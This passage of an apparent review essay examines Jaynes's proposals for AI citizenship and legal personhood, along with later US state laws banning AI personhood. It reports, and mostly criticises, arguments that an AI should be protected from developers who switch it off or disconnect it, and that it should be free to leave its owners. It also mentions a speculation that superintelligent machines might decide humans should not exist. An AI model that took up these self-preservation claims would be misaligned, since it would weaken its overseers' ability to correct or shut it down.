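3. own the components it needs, and any other non-biological ones that it buys, builds or receives as gifts;
4. recognition as a person before the law, including a lawyer, indictment by a grand jury and freedom from having to testify against itself;
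5. equal protection of the law, without discrimination;
6. seek freedom from human servitude, whoever holds the patents and copyrights;
7. seek representation in court by a human or by an expert system that the law accepts as competent;
8. protection from lawsuits involving matters that it cannot competently understand, such as human emotion, with a grand jury deciding what it can understand.

Jaynes's right to self-expression covers code as well as speech. A learning system could write whatever code it needed, and it would own any code that nobody could trace to a human author. Jaynes thinks that courts could infer the machine's intentions from this code, and that without the right they could hardly charge a developer with negligence. But the right might well make developers harder to hold liable, because a developer facing a lawsuit could argue that the harmful code belonged to the machine.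 Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared this kind of escape from liability. The right not to testify could make liability even harder to prove if it covered the machine's records, which may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

The right to life is also unclear. Jaynes does not count cutting the power as murder, because the machine's personality would resume when the power came back, and compares a power cut to making a person miss a meal. Tampering with the code that holds the machine's sense of self might kill it. But Jaynes wants to protect systems such as IBM's Watson from developers who disconnect them from the internet and electricity. A machine that is never reconnected is no better off than one that is deleted, and Jaynes does not say how long developers may leave a machine off.

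American citizens have rights to self-expression, life and property, and Jaynes argues that the law can recognise human beings as persons because they have these rights. A machine with the same rights would therefore need the same recognition. But a machine that legally owned its components would already be a legal person, at least for that purpose. So the dispute is over whether a machine should have these rights at all, and Jaynes argues that it should mainly because it can write code.

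This part of the list also complicates Jaynes's answer to Bryson and her co-authors. In a footnote, Jaynes calls their arguments logically valid but thinks they show how tenuous the idea of a legal person is, since few humans would meet their criteria. Jaynes suggests that personhood may be the wrong condition for legal protection.

This reply is promising because many countries have laws against cruelty to animals without making animals legal persons, and a legislature could similarly forbid people to delete certain machines. But Jaynes still demands personhood. The two positions are consistent if lawmakers grant protection first and personhood follows from it. Even then, the machine becomes a legal person that may have no money to compensate its victims. Jaynes replies only that courts could still award money if the machine had the right to own property, which does not help if it owns very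 little.

### The convict's backup and the employee's debt

Jaynes is more original on the practical difficulties. A court might sentence an NBI to several years in a correctional facility while a backup copy remains on another system or in the cloud. Imprisoning the copy without a trial would violate the presumption of innocence. A separate trial would have to start over, and Jaynes worries that evidence from the first might be unavailable or that the new jury might acquit. If the state leaves the copy alone, the sentence may accomplish little. Jaynes concludes that existing sentencing methods are inadequate but doesn't propose a replacement.

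The answer might depend on when somebody made the copy. A copy from a month before the crime has done nothing wrong, and punishing it would be like punishing a burglar's twin. A copy from the day after would remember committing the crime and might plan to commit another, so letting it go free would be harder to justify. The public register of programs that Chopra and White considered would at least help a court count the copies.

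The other difficulty is that companies spend heavily on developing AI and expect a return, but a machine with a right to seek freedom from servitude could leave. Jaynes considers letting the machine repay its developer out of its wages. Using figures for an average worker with a bachelor's degree, Jaynes estimates that it might earn $2.1 million over thirty years of forty-hour weeks. Depending on the job, it might have to work for about thirty years or for hundreds before it was free.

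It could be much longer than that. At Jaynes's rate, the machine earns $70,000 a year. If it had cost $100 million to develop, it would need about 1,430 years to repay the debt, or 340 years working round the clock, excluding electricity and interest. At an interest rate of 0.3 per cent, even a machine working round the clock would owe more every year. A thousand copies working ordinary hours could repay the original $100 million in about seventeen months, but if each copy were a separate citizen, it is not obvious why they should all work to pay for the development of one.

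Jaynes compares this arrangement to the contracts under which immigrants worked for whoever had paid for their passage to America, but notes that the machine never chose to exist. Jaynes then compares it to slavery, citing Solum for the argument that AIs are born natural slaves. Solum sets out that argument but rejects it. He adds that even if it succeeded, owners could free their AIs, and an AI that remained a slave might still be entitled to some due process and dignity. Readers who knew Solum only from Jaynes's sentence could easily think that Solum supported the argument.

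Solum also discusses the investors' problem in a footnote. If nobody can own an AI, perhaps nobody will pay to create one. Solum replies that most people would not accept human slavery even if it made the slaves better off overall, and adds that people may have a duty not to bring AIs into the world as slaves. Jaynes leaves the problem open, writing that governments must work out how to compensate investors before they protect NBIs, but should also draw up a charter of rights "as soon as physically possible".

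Jaynes urges haste partly because superintelligent machines may remember how people treated their predecessors and decide that humans should not exist, though Jaynes admits that this may be far-fetched. Lawmakers could revise the charter as new cases arose, and an ethics committee like the one that accompanied the Human Genome Project would advise on policy. Jaynes also wants companies to consider not just profit but what individuals and communities are able to do, an idea adapted from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, a town that gives everyone a bicycle has treated people equally, but those who cannot ride still need a bus. Jaynes does not work out what comparable help a machine would need.

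### The missing case for citizenship

Jaynes never defends the assumption that states should make machines citizens. Jaynes says the paper cannot adequately address how a machine could become a citizen in a country without a monarch. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people "born or naturalized" in the United States, and Jaynes recognizes that officials might refuse a machine because it was never born. Jaynes also concedes that citizenship gives an NBI few useful protections, and that Saudi Arabia had not adequately addressed whether Sophia received any.

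More surprisingly, the rights Jaynes lists barely depend on citizenship. Jaynes gives them to all non-biological intelligences, not just to citizens, and then limits them to systems that can write unforeseen code, so a stateless machine could qualify while Sophia might not. The list leaves out the rights to vote, stand for office, carry a passport and remain in the country. Most of the rights it includes are ones a foreign tourist already has in the United States. Jaynes also predicts that advanced machines will have to live away from human society, perhaps in remote computer farms or on other planets, which makes it harder to see why they would want citizenship.

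Some existing proposals could have filled these gaps. Jaynes does not cite Chopra and White, who had explained how a program could act for someone else without being a person, and how a dependent person differs from an independent one. Pagallo (2018), in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, warned that scholars and policymakers often confuse legal agents with legal persons. Jaynes mentions the European Union's robotics initiatives only in passing in the conclusion, although the Parliament's proposals for compulsory insurance and compensation funds address the problem of a machine that cannot pay.

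Jaynes never explains what the title means by calling citizenship "the exception to the rule". Perhaps the rule is that a state must recognise something as a person before admitting it as a citizen, and Sophia shows that a state can grant citizenship first. On this reading, citizenship would matter to the argument because a state that had given a machine a citizen's rights and duties could hardly deny that the machine was able to hold any. But the state would have to give the machine some actual rights or duties, and Saudi Arabia never said that Sophia had any.

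## How the paper has been received, and what Jaynes wrote next

So far, Jaynes has done more with the 2020 paper than anyone else. An addendum, Jaynes's *Citizenship as the exception to the rule* (2020), went online in *AI and Society* that November. It corrects the paper's terminology and expands on a possibility the paper had addressed only briefly, that an AI could accidentally gain legal protection or even citizenship if surgeons built it into the body of a human citizen. Jaynes also worries that a person with enough machinery inside them might stop counting as human and lose their citizenship.

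### The corrected terms

Jaynes admits that the original paper "muddled" the term non-biological intelligence. The addendum replaces it with a table of fifteen terms. The most useful distinction is between a "dormant/static" AI system, which cannot extend its own code unless somebody intervenes, and a "self-learning" one, which engineers build to extend its own code. In 2020 Jaynes wanted rights only for systems that could write code their programmers never intended, and "self-learning" would give lawmakers a name for them. Other entries separate machines from people who have partly merged with machines. The cyborg, at the far end of this range, cannot truly be classified as either computer-based or organic.

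The table also creates a conflict with the 2020 paper, which rejected consciousness as a test. Jaynes now reserves the term "non-biological intelligence system" for a computerised system that develops a sense of consciousness or sentience, so a court using this definition would have to apply that test. Jaynes also puts Sophia in this category without offering any evidence that the robot is conscious.

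### Citizenship by implant

Jaynes starts by observing that governments in liberal societies have little power to stop adults from changing their own bodies. A patient who receives an implant can claim to own it. According to Jaynes, this ownership makes the device part of the patient in more than a physical sense. Because the patient is a citizen, an intelligent device that is part of the patient would have the same legal protection, without a legislature or court having to decide anything about AI.

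The argument is weakest where it infers that a device is part of a person because that person owns it. People own cars and houses without sharing their citizenship with them. Jaynes's own examples also show that the patient may not own the device. A lender may have paid for the implant, or a hospital may want an experimental limb back when the trial ends. If ownership made a device part of its owner, a device owned by a lender or hospital would be part of that institution, not the patient.

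The protection would still belong to the patient if the device counted as part of her because it works as part of her body, which is a more plausible basis than ownership. Suppose a vandal disables a woman's neural implant and a court awards her $50,000 for her loss. If her surgeon fits a newer model the following year and throws the old one away, the surgeon has not killed a citizen. The implant is like Christopher Stone's polluted stream when only the landowners can sue.

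The idea is useful in a case that has little to do with AI. Jaynes fears that lenders will repossess implants as they repossess cars, possibly killing the patient. Suppose someone borrows $80,000 for a prosthetic arm that surgeons connect to the nerves, and then misses the payments. The lender may have a claim to take the arm back if it is ordinary property, but should have to sue for the money instead if it is part of the patient. That seems right, but it would be equally right for a steel hip with no software in it.

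An implant could still have some of a citizen's influence without being a citizen. Jaynes imagines implants that lead their users to vote for the weaker candidate, even when the stronger one shares most of the users' values. If a company sold the same implant to a million voters, a single software update might change more votes than any machine citizen could cast. Jaynes presents his example as far-fetched, but it is a better reason for concern than accidental citizenship, and denying the implant citizenship would not prevent it.

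### Losing citizenship

Jaynes argues that machines already do work that once required an educated human. If society still refuses to accept that advanced machines can carry out civic duties, Jaynes thinks it will end up refusing to treat heavily augmented people as human too. They would then fall outside human rights law, and at best the United Nations might recognize them as "nationless persons".

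This doesn't follow. A state can consider a freestanding machine unfit for jury service without doubting the fitness of a juror with a bionic arm. Citizenship also usually depends on birthplace, parentage or naturalisation, and implants change none of these.

Jaynes's addendum describes a case in which people have copied their minds into computers, and two of them produce a child who has never had a body. The parents remember what emotions felt like, but the child has no such memories and seems to think before settling on an emotion. Jaynes uses the case to ask whether emotion needs a body, not to discuss citizenship. But the child is a much harder case for citizenship law than any patient, because its parents were citizens and nobody gave birth to it.

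Jaynes asks regulators to decide whether bionic people have a greater or lesser claim to citizenship, and whether separate laws should apply to them to prevent elitism or segregation. A legislature could settle most of this with one sentence providing that no medical device affects anyone's citizenship. Jaynes leans toward a more elaborate scheme in which augmented people would have extra responsibilities, partly to slow the spread of implants among the rich. That scheme would itself divide citizens into two classes, according to whether they have implants.

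### The sergeant's arm

Two articles from 2021 continue the argument about augmented bodies. In one, *The legal ambiguity of advanced assistive bionic prosthetics*, Jaynes imagines a retired sergeant who lost an arm in combat and is testing a prosthetic controlled by self-learning software. A nurse says the sergeant groped her during several rehabilitation sessions. The sergeant seems confused or indignant when she objects. The arm has no sense of touch, and after a training period it moves without conscious instructions so that its movements look natural.

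The court has to find out whether the sergeant meant to do it, had an impulse without being aware of it, or had nothing to do with it. If the sergeant is not at fault, the court turns to the manufacturer, the programmer and the technicians who adjusted the arm. If none of them is at fault, Jaynes proposes that the court ask whether the software is sentient.

The case is a good one because an arm that acts on half-formed impulses is much easier to imagine than a robot citizen. But the last step is a mistake, because failing to find a guilty human is no evidence that the software has a mind, and Jaynes has stipulated that it has no sentience comparable to a human's. A criminal court that doubts the sergeant's intent can acquit without naming another culprit. The nurse may still deserve compensation, and a legislature could make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, as it could for the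 care home's lifting robot.

The case is also a problem for the addendum. If an implant shares its owner's status because it is part of its owner, then the sergeant seems responsible for groping the nurse. To defend the sergeant, a lawyer would have to argue that the arm acted separately. Jaynes needs the device to be part of the patient when a lender tries to repossess it, but separate from the patient when it harms someone. A court could accept both, because the law already distinguishes a deliberate punch from an involuntary movement during a seizure, but it would then be treating the arm like any other limb, and the question of AI personhood would not arise.

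In the other article, *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus* (2021), Jaynes writes that an AI that can't be distinguished from a human ought to qualify for legal personhood, because testing people to see whether they are biologically human might violate their rights. This threshold differs from the ability to write one's own code, and it is rather more appealing, since few people would want the police to demand blood samples from anyone who seems mechanical. The argument supports a presumption that anyone who appears human is a person, but it doesn't help a machine whose manufacturer can prove it made it.

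Jaynes also tries out a definition of a "natural" human as a member of *Homo sapiens* who does not need computerised means to function, then raises the case of a patient with a pacemaker. That case is a real difficulty, but it is mainly a reason for lawmakers to avoid writing such a definition.

### Idaho, Utah and the states that followed

Jaynes returned to the subject in *AI and Society* with a three-page article, *Personhood for artificial intelligence?* (2024), whose subtitle calls events in Idaho and Utah "a cautionary tale". Both states had by then passed nonpersonhood statutes.

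Idaho's bill came first, in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and AI was not its main target. Liebman recounts that the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared legal rights for animals. She told colleagues about an orangutan that had supposedly brought its personhood with it to Florida, and a Texas brothel that had supposedly planned to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman calls such examples apocryphal. Asked whether anyone was seeking personhood for nonhumans in Idaho, Nichols said no and described the bill as "proactive". She was also worried about AI. The law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes her as saying that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences".

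Nichols's first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". That wording would have covered humans, who are animals, and arguably companies, so she replaced the draft within days. The final text, printed in the Idaho Code as *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Companies and other bodies that Idaho law recognised as legal persons before July 2022 keep that status. Senator Michelle Stennett asked why companies should be persons if no other nonhuman could be. Liebman reports that Nichols answered only that the bill would not interfere with companies.

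Utah's 2024 law is more thorough. *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and ten other categories, among them weather, plants and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include the courts and the legislature itself, although a later legislature could repeal the law. The Code defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations either of an individual or of a person "other than an individual", so an AI in Utah cannot have the legal status of a human or a company. The law would therefore deny personhood to Solum's trustee and his claimant, and to the European Parliament's electronic person.

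During the debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that legislators could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. Jaynes had similarly suggested in 2020 that personhood might be the wrong condition for legal protection. Utah's law seems to allow protection without personhood, at least if it takes the form of a duty on humans, such as a ban on deleting certain AI systems.

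The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional. In May 2025, a trial court held that the case was not one a court could decide and dismissed it without ruling on whether the law is valid.

Neither statute mentions citizenship, which in the United States is a federal matter. But they show how little a foreign grant of citizenship would do for a machine. If somebody knocked Sophia over in Salt Lake City, it could not sue as a French tourist could, because Utah's courts may not recognise an AI as a legal person, even if another country has made it a citizen. Its manufacturer would have to sue for damage to its property. The statutes also seem to prevent an AI from gaining personhood by being implanted in a human. A woman with an AI in her skull would still be a legal person in Utah, but that would not make the AI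 one.

Sources disagree on how many states have followed. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and bans in four (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee). The North Dakota entry looks wrong. Liebman explains that the state's 2023 bill began as a ban that would have covered even corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill.

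Tennessee's law, passed in April 2026, is also a definition, but it specifically targets AI. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. As filed, the bill would also have excluded them from "life" and "natural persons". The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons in its title. Tennessee's rule for reading its code is narrower than Utah's order to every court and agency, and a Tennessee judge might still have some freedom on questions the code doesn't address.

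Other bills have copied Utah or gone further. Missouri's *HB 721*, from the 2025 session, has nearly the same list, including atmospheric gases. AI Frontiers describes newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, has cited the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image, and has said that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules by its December deadline, so his bill may not get much further this year.

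Republicans sponsored the laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee, but in Kentucky a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, plans a bill under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Bryson and her co-authors would recognise her second aim, to stop people using AI to escape liability. A legislature can pursue that aim without banning AI personhood, by making the humans liable, and a ban does not by itself decide which human should be liable.

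These declarations about sentience are harder to defend than the bans. A legislature can decide who may own property, because ownership is a legal status, but whether a machine feels anything is a question of fact, and a vote cannot change the answer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, reports that many share almost identical wording and have met almost no organised opposition.

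### Who else has taken up the argument

Outside Jaynes's own work, the 2020 paper has received little attention. Harris and Anthis gave it two sentences in a 2021 literature review, stressing its urgency and the capabilities-based altruism Jaynes adapted from Amartya Sen, neither of which makes the paper unusual. Nobody appears to have published a sustained rebuttal.

Liebman covers much of the same ground as Jaynes, but Jaynes's article is not among the nine works he lists as overviews of the debate on AI personhood, which include those of Solum and of Bryson and her co-authors. He also does not mention it when he describes earlier scholarship on the nonpersonhood statutes. He names an article there by Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that AI could run.

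Yet Liebman makes the inference that the 2020 paper needed, from citizenship to personhood. He writes that Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship "and, implicitly, personhood", which would make Sophia the one exception to the rule that no jurisdiction has recognised an AI as a person. But the Saudi government has never released any document to substantiate the grant, and he thinks it was probably a publicity stunt. If he is right, Sophia may never have been a citizen, and the inference would have no basis.

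The case for keeping personhood available has meanwhile moved away from rights that machines might deserve. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. An agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to take these away, even if it feels no dread. This answers Bryson's objection that nothing a court can impose will matter to a machine, but only if the agent plans around such losses. AI Frontiers concedes that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would change an AI's behaviour. This approach also has to be better than holding the owner liable, and it probably isn't for an agent whose owner can switch it off.

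AI Frontiers discusses citizenship only briefly. It suggests that an AI allowed to vote might come to adopt human norms of civic duty, but offers no evidence. Elsewhere it warns that one company could create huge numbers of digital voters, and it recommends addressing that danger by banning AI voting rather than every kind of legal status for AI. A legislature could then let an AI sign contracts but not vote.

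Jaynes's list of eight rights mixed protections that any company might have with others, such as the right to life, that normally belong to human beings. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) separate the two by distinguishing fictional legal personhood from legal identity. The law creates fictional persons, of which a company is the standard example, for its own purposes and can dissolve them. Legal identity is what a state recognises when it registers the birth of a child, who does not exist for the state's convenience. Much of the trouble with Jaynes's employee, who must work off its development costs for centuries, comes from treating it both as a company, from which investors may expect a return, and as a person, from whom they may not.

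Simon Chesterman argued in 2026 that legal systems could grant AI personality but should not do so yet. In practice this is close to AI Frontiers' position, and for now it gives an AI no more than Utah's nonpersonhood statute does. But if somebody built a system with a serious claim to personality, a judge in a state without such a statute could at least hear the argument, while a judge in Utah would have to wait for the legislature.
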